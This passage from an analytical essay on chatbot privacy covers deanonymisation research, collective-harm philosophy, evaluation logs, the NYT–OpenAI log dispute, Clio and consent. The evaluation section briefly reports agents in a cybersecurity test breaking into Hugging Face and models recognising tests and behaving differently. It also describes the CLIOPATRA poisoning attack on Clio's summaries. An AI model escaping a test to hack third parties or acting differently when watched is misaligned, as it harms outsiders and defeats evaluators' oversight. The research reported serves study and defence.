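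Each identification has a single victim, and the attacker could leave her out. But other people can make her harder to find. In the Hacker News search, at 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues' system found 68.3% of the accounts when it had 1,000 to choose from and 55.2% when it had 89,000. This measures Regan's idea that one person's privacy depends on other people having some, since someone without a link to her real name is safer among many others without one. The result is also discouraging, because a crowd 89 times as large protected only another 13 people in every hundred.

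### Private chats or public text

Private chats could contribute to these harms as training data, as text an attacker analyses, or as a file an attacker searches for matches. Opting out of training affects only the first of these.

The evidence that training on private chats helps models identify people or infer details about them is weak. Staab and colleagues checked whether their models had memorized the Reddit comments and found almost nothing except common quotations and web addresses. A model needs general knowledge to infer from the phrase "hook turn" that a writer lives in Melbourne, and public text supplies that knowledge. In Lermen and colleagues' film test, giving the model more computation for reasoning raised the share of matches from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision, so memory can't fully explain the matches.

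Wen and Li measured the contribution of public text more directly by running four models with and without web search. Three open models named 15–28% of the interviewees without search. They must have learned about these people in training, probably from public pages, since Wen and Li had chosen people who had them. Search accounted for much of the rest. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the models identified them more than 88% of the time.

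None of these studies compared a model trained on private chats with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Developers say that chats improve their models, and better models are generally better at this kind of inference. But open models also have this ability, and most of the facts come from web pages, so a complete ban on training with private chats probably wouldn't eliminate it.

The stored chats matter much more than the training. The studies by Zaman and Garimella and by Pham and colleagues both needed the logs themselves. If OpenAI deleted Ruth's conversation after a month and never trained on it, nobody could later analyse it or match it to her other writing. If OpenAI both trained on the conversation and kept the log, the log would be the greater danger to Ruth and Helen.

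### What people stop saying

The chilling effect that worried Regan could do damage even if nobody ever identified or profiled anyone.

The best-known evidence that surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive topics predates chatbots. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the June 2013 disclosures about US National Security Agency surveillance. Views fell immediately, and the longer-term trend changed from growth to decline. Because the study measured behaviour, it is stronger evidence than a survey. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and page views can't show who stopped reading, or why.

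The evidence about chatbots is much weaker. In Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan's *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), 400 college and university students considered AI systems that infer personal data to predict who will drop out of a course or choose job candidates. The students expected harms such as stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, even from data they didn't regard as especially private. But the study covered what they expected, not what they would do, and it didn't include chatbots.

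Zaman and Garimella's data seem to show the opposite of self-censorship. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they collected, and the typical user first disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. But these users gave researchers their complete histories for money, so they were probably less worried than most. A more basic limitation is that chat logs don't record the questions people decided not to ask, so a civil servant who doesn't ask a chatbot how to report corruption looks the same in the data as one who has nothing to report.

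Researchers could adapt Penney's method. In September 2026, many users learned that contractors read ChatGPT conversations. A developer could check whether the share of questions about health, law or politics then fell more than the share about cooking. Outside researchers would need the developer's data to do this.

Pseudonymity may decline just as gradually. An investigator could always have spent hours tracking down one forum user, but most people were safe because nobody would bother. At $1 to $4 a profile, more people might try. People can partly protect themselves by writing less, as the film test shows, so this loss is not fully indivisible. But people who depend on others' frankness, such as readers of an open forum about Huntington's disease, have no such option if the others stop posting. Lermen and colleagues warn of this chilling effect, but their experiments measure only how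 easily people can be identified, not how they react.

Trust is also shared, if Hirsch is right that every company loses some when one of them abuses it. The recent lawsuits against OpenAI show that some users feel misled, but they don't show that many people now use chatbots differently.

### One chat among billions

If a chat makes no detectable difference to a model, it is hard to see how including it could harm anyone. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference that a single document makes. The researchers repeated the last stage of the main training run for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers publish its training data and the exact order in which the data was used. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared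 the result with the developers' original run, which was identical except for these insertions.

Training once on a new document raised the probability the model assigned to each word fragment in it by about 2.2% on average. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than the document it was paired with. Each document therefore affects the model, but an observer can rarely detect the effect. A test that wrongly flags 1% of documents absent from the training data would correctly flag only 3.8% of those present. Combining the evidence from 13 pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection.

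Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted into the training data also became about 4.3% more probable per fragment, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. This is an information externality in a real model. For an inserted paper, it accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total gain in probability, and the paper's own inclusion accounted for the other third.

Some text is easier to detect. When the researchers set a separate threshold for short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test detected 52% of them. Chats are short too, with a median of 45 words per conversation in the larger of Pham and colleagues' datasets, so Ruth's might be easier to detect than a scientific paper. However, *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) finds that the number of times a sentence appears in training explains less than 1% of the variation in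 how well a model predicts it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers harms that work this way. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current to a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one press makes, but after a thousand presses all of them are in severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

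Shelly Kagan doubts that many acts can together cause harm when no single act makes a difference. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan argues that if a thousand button presses together cause agony, at least one must make a difference that the victim would notice. Nobody knows which one, so each torturer should count the chance that it is his. As an invented example, suppose that a model learns to spot early signs of Huntington's disease once it has trained on 1,000 relevant conversations, and that 10,000 people would then lose the chance not to know whether they have it. If the number of other people who each share one such conversation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,999, one more person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of bringing the total to 1,000. Sharing a conversation therefore exposes five people in expectation, which is a serious matter.

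Mark Budolfson has replied that the numbers are rarely so favourable to this argument. If about 50,000 people in the example always share such conversations, the chance that one more will make the difference is practically zero. A large chatbot company seems closer to this situation, since it has far more conversations than it needs to learn most common patterns. Kagan's calculation may still apply to rare diseases or small languages.

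In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky offers a way to hold contributors responsible without this calculation. Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if it changes nothing by itself, as long as the result could still fail because there are too few such acts. By this standard, Ruth helps to build the model's ability to predict illness if it is still possible that too few people will share.

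Ruth's position, however, is very different from that of the torturers, who know what they are doing together. Parfit's principle is aimed at people who know this, whereas Ruth wanted advice about her parents. Parfit also describes the reverse case, in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men, and each man receives too little of any one pint to notice. By the same reasoning, people who share conversations that make a chatbot better at explaining illness may do real good. OpenAI appeals to this possibility with the name of its training switch.

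OpenAI has much less of an excuse than the user, because it decides whether to train on all the chats, and the effect of that decision is large and foreseeable. Excusing the decision because each chat does little harm would be like one person pressing a thousand buttons that together cause pain and pointing out that no single press hurt.

Whether training on Ruth's chat harms Helen therefore depends on what the model later does. If it repeats Helen's diagnosis, including the chat harmed her, however unlikely that was beforehand. If it instead predicts illness from a pattern that thousands of chats support, including this one probably harmed nobody, although the company's use of them all may have. The breach of Helen's confidence is a separate complaint that doesn't depend on any effect on the model.

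### The harms compared

The table applies to harms from training and to the related harms that language models make easier.

| Harm | Non-rivalrous? | Indivisible? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats someone's personal details | No, it falls on the person concerned | No | Strong for text that appears many times; weak for a chat that appears once |
| A model infers someone's traits | No, it falls on the person concerned | No | Strong, but accuracy varies widely between groups |
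| Someone identifies a pseudonymous writer | No, it falls on the writer | No | Strong for people with a large public record; moderate for chatbot users |
| Pseudonyms protect people less in general | Yes | Partly, since people who write little are safer | Strong that identification is now cheap; very weak on how people respond |
| People stop asking or discussing sensitive things | Yes, for everyone who would have benefited | Yes | Moderate for Wikipedia in 2013; very weak for chatbots |
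| People lose trust in chatbots in general | Yes | Mostly | Weak, mainly complaints and lawsuits |

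## Evaluation logs and the competing value of outside checks

An evaluation log is often the best evidence of how an AI system behaves, so outsiders have a stronger reason to see it than to see ordinary chats. How much sharing the log reduces privacy depends on where the test material came from.

### What the logs contain

A log entry usually holds the instructions for a test, the model's answer, any reasoning it wrote first, the actions it took with other software, and a score. If researchers invented the test, for example by making up a company whose accounts hide a fraud, the log contains almost no personal data.

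Tests based on real work contain more personal information. OpenAI has asked outside contractors to upload work from their past or current jobs to see how well its models handle realistic tasks, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026). A contractor can agree to this for herself, but a client letter or staff spreadsheet may name people who know nothing about it. The ChatGPT conversations that contractors read and score have the same problem, as Ruth's chat about Helen shows.

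Logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, can expose far more people than chat logs do. Suppose Ruth tells an agent in one sentence to sort her mailbox, and the developer later checks the session to see whether the agent followed her instructions. The agent had to open her messages to sort them, so the log may include what Helen, their parents, the clinic and Ruth's employer wrote to her, even if none of them has used the product.

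Even a test with a made-up scenario can collect real data if the agent gets out of the test environment. If the agent copied someone else's database, for example, the log could hold the contents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

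### Checking as a public good

The results of a good safety test are close to what economists call a public good. If a tester publishes evidence that a model deceives people, one reader's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. If the developer then fixes the model, people who never use it also benefit, such as the owners of websites that its agents visit. As with Bob and Sally's radio station, we should therefore expect too little checking, because the developer bears the cost and the embarrassment while most of the benefit goes to other people.

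Evidence that only a few people may read is a club good. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public had to take much of the support for those conclusions on trust.

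Evaluators also want access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model may do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. Checking for these problems means reading records of training and of the company's own use of the model. Those records show employees at work, and probably sometimes the people they write about.

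People share an interest in keeping details of their lives from strangers and an interest in knowing whether AI systems are safe. These interests conflict only over logs that contain personal data.

### Who now has access

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) as assessors.

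The terms differ considerably. Those in the table come from the evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from passages by OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it can see or use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
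| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Training and test transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers one large training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
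| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Users' data barely features in these arrangements. Anthropic says it doesn't simply publish its safety information because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help competing developers. Transluce's terms let OpenAI request redaction of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could include a user's details, but the terms don't mention users. OpenAI says assessors may receive training and evaluation data, which could include some consumer chats because OpenAI trains on them by default.

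But assessors looking for deceptive models are few and have little reason to read about Helen's illness. Two teams of six add much less exposure than the hundreds of contractors OpenAI was hiring to rate chats. Working on company equipment also helps, because an evaluator that keeps its own copies of logs creates another place they could be stolen from. METR reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

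So far, critics have mostly complained that evaluators get too little access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, and Transluce acknowledges that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

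### The publishers' demand for ChatGPT logs

Courts can order a company to disclose records it would not share voluntarily. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Other news organisations have also sued. The publishers wanted to read ChatGPT's responses to users to show that it reproduces their work.

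In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. For several months, a lawsuit between companies overrode the privacy choices of people who had no part in it. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant ones. Wang rejected this, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. Stein reasoned that users, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded, had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, which is true of Ruth but not of Helen.

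The dispute then moved to what OpenAI delivered. According to Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* ("OpenAI hid evidence in the ChatGPT copyright case"), the publishers first asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI negotiated the number down. Sizov reports that the sample arrived in December 2025 so heavily redacted that it was allegedly "unusable". He attributes that word to the court, but it appears among the publishers' allegations, so it is unsafe to treat it as a ruling. Heavy redaction would make copied articles harder to identify, because news articles are full of names, and software that strips names from a chat would also strip them from any article the chatbot had copied.

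In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their work, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Sizov gives the details, all of them allegations:

- An OpenAI engineer testified in April that the company had already searched its training data for copyrighted journalism.
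- Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations and used them internally to judge how far ChatGPT was infringing on other people's work.
- Soon after the lawsuit began, OpenAI introduced a filter, part of a set of tools called Project Giraffe, to detect and record copied passages in ChatGPT's answers.
- OpenAI deleted billions of answers despite an order to preserve them, and it replaced millions of conversations in the sample.

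The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample as evidence, to treat it as established that the logs would show extensive copying, and to make OpenAI reimburse them for the cost of pursuing the evidence. OpenAI calls the accusations false. Its spokesman said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case.

If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, OpenAI had already built a collection nearly four times the size of the sample, which would undermine its complaint that preparing the logs was too burdensome. The privacy objection would still partly hold, because letting a company analyse its own records exposes users less than giving those records to an opponent's lawyers. But OpenAI also benefits from the objection, and the users have no lawyer in the case to say which risk they prefer.

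As of early November 2026, the judge had not ruled on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are claiming infringement of 10.8 million works. OpenAI's summary of the litigation lists two orders narrowing the claims. Neither the accusations about hidden tools nor OpenAI's denial is a court finding.

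### Clio: summaries without transcripts

Aggregate analysis is meant to give outsiders useful information without showing them any transcripts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's version, in which Claude reads the conversations and people see only summaries of large groups of them.

Suppose Ruth had asked Claude about Helen, and Clio's sample included the chat. Claude would first write a short description of the request, leaving out private details, perhaps "advice on telling parents about an inherited illness". Software would group this with similar descriptions and discard any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude would then write a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check would remove any that still contained private information. An analyst might see that 400 people had asked how to discuss a genetic diagnosis with relatives.

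Clio recovered the right topic categories with 94% accuracy in a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, and it revealed that the company's safety filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs.

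The privacy protection relies on Claude following instructions, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that it can fail. The researchers ran a copy of Clio on public chats and added invented medical ones. Their simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the pool. With Claude models running the system on 1,000 chats, the attacker confidently named the person's disease in 17% of cases, always correctly. With 100,000 chats, it did so in only 2% of cases, even though it knew five symptoms, and those answers were also all correct.

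Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when a study would take place or what it would ask, and the chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the protection then depends on the attack being inconvenient. Kairouz also works on Google's rival system. The falling success rate supports Anthropic's view that an ordinary user runs little risk, but it is not a guarantee, and the few people who remain exposed could lose a great deal.

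Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo, which contradicted earlier research. The researchers could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but they never saw a conversation. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not.

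These protections limit what outsiders can check. Because nobody reads the conversations, a badly worded question can sort them into misleading groups without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", so that a correct answer given without hedging becomes "overconfidence". The published accuracy figures cover conversation topics but not judgements about Claude's behaviour, which safety evaluators need most. Clio can show how millions of people use a chatbot, but it misses rare events, such as one case of extreme misuse, and investigating a break-in requires the transcripts.

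### Protecting each person while exposing the group

Google's approach replaces Clio's layers of instructions with differential privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it when grouping conversations and when choosing the keywords from which the software writes its summaries. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations involving images, without anyone looking at an image or a prompt.

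The total ε for everything they published was at most 0.04, so adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any published result by at most about 1.04. For 25 conversations that limit rises to e^1, or about 2.7. For a community that contributes 250, it is over 22,000, which is no limit in practice.

Facts about groups can therefore be clearly visible. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report which countries and languages the conversations came from, and Tamkin and colleagues found that people writing in Japanese and Chinese discussed elder care more often than others did. Neither finding seems likely to hurt anyone. But suppose a summary showed speakers of a persecuted minority's language asking unusually often how to leave the country. A hostile government could act against all speakers of that language, including people who had never used a chatbot.

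By the removal test, this harm would be a public bad for that minority, because one speaker could delete all her chats and the finding would stay the same. Differential privacy even guarantees that no one speaker can prevent the finding, since it makes the result hardly depend on any one person's data. The developer could still protect everyone at once by withholding the finding, but that would also keep it from people trying to help the minority.

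Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that summaries could violate the privacy of a community, though they think it unlikely, and Clio did not support analysis by geography. Anthropic's 2026 rules protect small groups, such as one recognisable congregation, but don't count patterns in large populations as a privacy harm. Anthropic leaves other worries about group privacy to the people who design and approve each study. Excluding large populations is reasonable because research on how people use AI consists largely of such patterns, and there is little reason to hide, for example, that many users are job hunting. But a group's size is a poor guide to the danger its members face, because a persecuted minority can have millions of members.

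### Do evaluation logs cause the same harm as training data?

Most evaluation logs don't pose the same privacy risk as training data. Training can teach a model to repeat someone's phone number, but storing a test result does not, unless the developer later trains on it. Logs of invented tests contain no real person's private information, so a developer that cited users' privacy as a reason to withhold them would protect no one and would deprive the public of evidence.

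Logs built from real conversations or agents' sessions carry the same risks as stored chats. Someone could search them for a name, infer a writer's illness or match a pseudonym to a person, each of which would harm an individual. The logs cause shared harm when someone summarises them by group, or if people stop asking sensitive questions because they expect lawyers and testers to read them. The publishers' case would be a good opportunity to measure that change in behaviour, since the order to keep deleted chats affected users in a known period and exempted some business customers, who could serve as a comparison.

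Developers could avoid much of the conflict by testing agents on invented mailboxes instead of Ruth's. But models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which Apollo gives as one reason why outside testing of finished models is not enough. The more obviously artificial a mailbox is, the less developers can infer from a good result about what the agent would do with a real one.

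## The argument that individual consent is not enough

When Judge Stein let news publishers have 20 million ChatGPT conversations, one reason was that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. Ruth did, but some of what she gave away was Helen's. One argument against the individual consent framework holds that, for some harms, no amount of agreement by users could put this right:

1. Consent can license only effects on the person who gives it.
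2. Sharing data with AI developers affects other people.
3. Some of those effects cannot be separated person by person.
4. So no set of individual consents makes those effects legitimate.

### Notices that hardly anyone reads

This argument differs from the more familiar complaint that people don't understand what they agree to. Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) gives the best-known version of that complaint. Solove uses "privacy self-management" to mean a system that gives people notice, access and a choice, and leaves them to manage their own privacy. Cofone (2023), in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, cites an estimate from the 2000s that an average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of all the websites and apps she uses. Another study found that fewer than 5% of people read them.

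*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes an experiment by the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar and colleagues in which simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on what readers understood or how much they were willing to disclose. Solove thinks this problem can't be solved, because a notice long enough to explain the risks is too long for people to read. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, Solove still can't say with confidence whether to share personal details on Facebook.

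Solove would keep consent but weaken it. Most agreement to data use would count as "murky" consent, giving a company only a narrow licence that regulators could find invalid. The company would have to ask more carefully as the risk rose, stay within what people reasonably expect, put those people's interests ahead of its own, and avoid unreasonable risks. It couldn't start training AI on people's data just by adding a line to its privacy policy, unless they would reasonably have expected that use. Solove also sees a danger in more explicit consent. People click on European cookie banners to make them go away, and the company, now holding a recorded "yes", may feel emboldened to do more with the data.

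Even if a trustworthy program read every policy for Ruth and told her in a few seconds exactly what could happen to her chat, she could still agree to let contractors read about Helen's diagnosis. She might decide to leave out Helen's name, but that protection would depend on Ruth's tact. If a published summary reveals that speakers of a persecuted minority's language are asking how to leave the country, a speaker who has never used a chatbot is exposed no matter how well the users understood their terms.

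*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a difficulty that lies somewhere between these two complaints. A voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks can't foresee everything the resulting model could make her appear to say, however carefully she reads the terms, because some uses haven't been thought of yet. She also can't practically withdraw her recordings' influence once the model has learned from them. But she is both the person who agreed and the person harmed, so the company could deal with part of the problem by asking her again before each new use.

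### Agreeing on someone else's behalf

The philosopher and law professor Heidi Hurd, whom Solove quotes, calls consent "moral magic" because it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". But one person's consent can't permit an intrusion on someone else's privacy.

Some people have recognised authority to consent for others. A parent can agree to a child's operation, and a member of parliament can vote for a tax that constituents will have to pay. Ruth has no such authority over Helen's affairs. It is less clear who can consent when something is shared. Either of two flatmates can normally let a friend into the kitchen. A conversation is shared in a similar way, but American laws differ on whose consent is needed to record one. Federal law generally lets one participant in a phone call consent to a recording, while California requires everyone's consent if the call is confidential.

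This difference now matters to AI companies. People have sued Otter.ai, arguing that it doesn't get every participant's consent before its Notetaker tool transcribes online meetings. A federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but let those about real-time interception and the collection of voice data go ahead, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the ruling could allow courts to treat Otter.ai as a third-party eavesdropper, and that it offers clues about similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot.

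The federal rule doesn't refute the premise that consent covers only the person who gives it, because a law can deny the silent participant a veto over the recording without treating her as having agreed to it. Neither rule does much to protect Helen, who took no part in the chat.

### Which effects on other people are inseparable

Sharing data with AI developers affects other people. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on some scientific papers, it also became better at predicting similar papers they had left out. But one person's sharing often makes no noticeable difference, so the premise is easier to defend as a claim about the combined effect of many people's sharing. That version puts less blame on any one user and more on the company that pools the data.

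Fewer harms are inseparable than the argument's supporters might expect. By the removal test, most harms from training data fall on one person at a time, and a company could spare that person alone. Helen's exposure is one of these harms. The consent framework fails her simply because it asks the wrong person for consent. OpenAI could, at least in principle, ask Helen, and if she agreed, her consent would license what happened to her.

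The argument applies to people who stop asking sensitive questions, and to findings that expose a whole community. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) gives another example. End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and the intended recipient can read them. If an encrypted app's users mostly belong to one political movement, having the app on your phone suggests that you do too, however good the encryption is. When everybody uses such apps, a journalist who needs one doesn't stand out.

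Knodel and colleagues worry about AI assistants that process encrypted messages. They recommend that companies never train shared models on encrypted content and that assistants generally stay off until users turn them on. If most people turned them on and the assistants sent their messages to a company's servers, a journalist who refused would stand out as one of the few people still keeping her messages secret. No one person could restore the protection she had when most people's messages were secret too. This argument about how privacy technology works is sound, but it doesn't show how many people would have to switch before she was in danger.

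### The tyranny of the minority

People who share their data can reveal things about people who refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", a choice "forced upon the majority by a consenting minority".

Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. It already knew about a few who had signed up for its baby shower registry. Its analysts worked out which purchases set these women apart, then searched other customers' records for the same purchases. These included unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls, according to Pistilli and Trevelin. A customer who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy could still get a high pregnancy score because of what Target had learned from other women.

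Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that refusing to share data protects people less as those who agree come closer to being a representative sample. Once the sample is representative, a company can infer a trait in everyone else from facts that are easy to observe, so it doesn't need to ask them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of a data market, each refusal likewise protects less as other people disclose more.

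"Tyranny" is a strong word for what the women on the registry did. They had signed up for a gift list, and probably few of them realised that their purchases would help Target predict pregnancy. Target decided to use their purchases this way and to score everyone else. It could have left any particular customer unscored, so her loss is an individual harm by the removal test. She had no way to refuse the scoring. Refusing only to contribute her data, as a chatbot's training switch allows, would have done almost nothing for her.

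### How many people would have to refuse

Barocas and Nissenbaum don't put a number on the threshold. For details that a model might repeat, one person's opt-out is enough, since a model can't memorize a chat it never trained on. Ruth's opt-out protects what she writes from then on, whatever other users do.

Patterns are different, because how accurately a company can estimate them depends on how many people remain, not on what share of users has left. Suppose that 20% of the people who write in a certain way have some medical condition. If a company estimates this figure from a random sample of 1,000 such people, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a million people, the margin is under a tenth of a point. With 250, it is about 5 points, so three-quarters of the original 1,000 would have to leave to double it.

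As a rough illustration, suppose a service has *N* = 100 million users and a model needs examples from 1,000 people with a trait before it can recognise the trait in others. If a share *p* of users have the trait, just over 1 − 1,000/(*N* × *p*) of them must refuse consent to prevent the model from learning to recognise it.

| How common the trait is | Users who have it | Share of them who must refuse |
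|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | more than 90% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | more than 50% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 500 | none, as there are already too few |

Among people of European descent, Huntington's disease is roughly as common as the trait in the third row. A model might need far more or far fewer than 1,000 examples, and accuracy declines gradually as the number falls. But for common traits the result hardly depends on the exact figure, and it would also hold under a much stricter consent rule. If the service trained only on users who opted in, and only 1% of users did, a million people would remain. About 10,000 of them would have a trait that affects one person in 100, ten times the assumed 1,000.

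Refusals can work when the relevant group is small and acts together. If 2,000 users speak a rare language, 1,001 of them could, by refusing, keep the model from learning a pattern that needs data from 1,000 speakers. Even then, the developer might learn the pattern from published research or by paying volunteers, as Zaman and Garimella did when they bought the complete chat histories of 1,057 people for their study.

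### Spillovers that need nobody's permission

To reach its conclusion, the four-step argument must also assume that an effect on someone is legitimate only if she has agreed to it, and hardly anybody believes that. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and that society gives the losers no right to be spared it. Similarly, a memoir affects the writer's family, and a new bakery takes customers from the old one. Some spillovers from data are welcome, such as when patients learn from other patients' reports about a treatment.

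Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that society accepts many of these effects because rules limit them. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to produce exhaust fumes, but governments set emission standards, and examinations have rules against cheating. In these cases, something other than each affected person's agreement justifies the effect. This reply supports only a weaker conclusion than the fourth step. Individual consents can't settle whether a shared effect is acceptable, so someone has to justify it in another way, and sometimes they can.

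"No set of individual consents" is also too strong, because consent from everybody affected would be enough. But unanimity is very hard to get. If each of 1,000 people has a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A rule requiring unanimity would let one person block the other 999, including those who want research into their own illness. By refusing, she would protect herself but also impose her preference on everybody else, as the minority who share their data do in Barocas and Nissenbaum's account. Decisions by vote or through representatives avoid the veto, but they bind people who disagreed.

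Consent can still be useful even if it isn't enough. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare data with medicine, where a patient is asked for consent only after an ethics board has judged that a trial's likely benefits make its risks reasonable. Researchers need both the board's approval and her consent to enrol her. In data protection, they argue, consent and anonymity have had to serve both purposes. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, also thinks that consent matters, but that clicking through online agreements doesn't count as consent.

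Solove defends leaving people some choice because many of them gladly trade data for discounts or free services, and a law that decided everything for them would be controlling. This argument is persuasive for what Ruth discloses about herself, but much weaker for what she discloses about Helen, whose autonomy is also at stake. Solove accepts part of this objection, since he would treat murky consent as invalid when it creates an unreasonable risk to society as well as to the person who agrees.

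### Legal grounds other than consent in Europe

Companies and lawyers can also object that the argument attacks a position not found in the law. In the European Union, as Pistilli and Trevelin point out, consent has not been the only legal basis for using personal data since at least 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests.

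Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. A developer that copies much of the web could hardly meet this standard, since it would have to find and ask everyone the pages mention. Legitimate interests suit it far better. The company has to pass three tests:

- It must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot that assists users.
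- The processing must be necessary for that interest, so a less intrusive method that works equally well rules it out.
- The interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the company's.

People can then object to the processing, but nobody has to ask them first.

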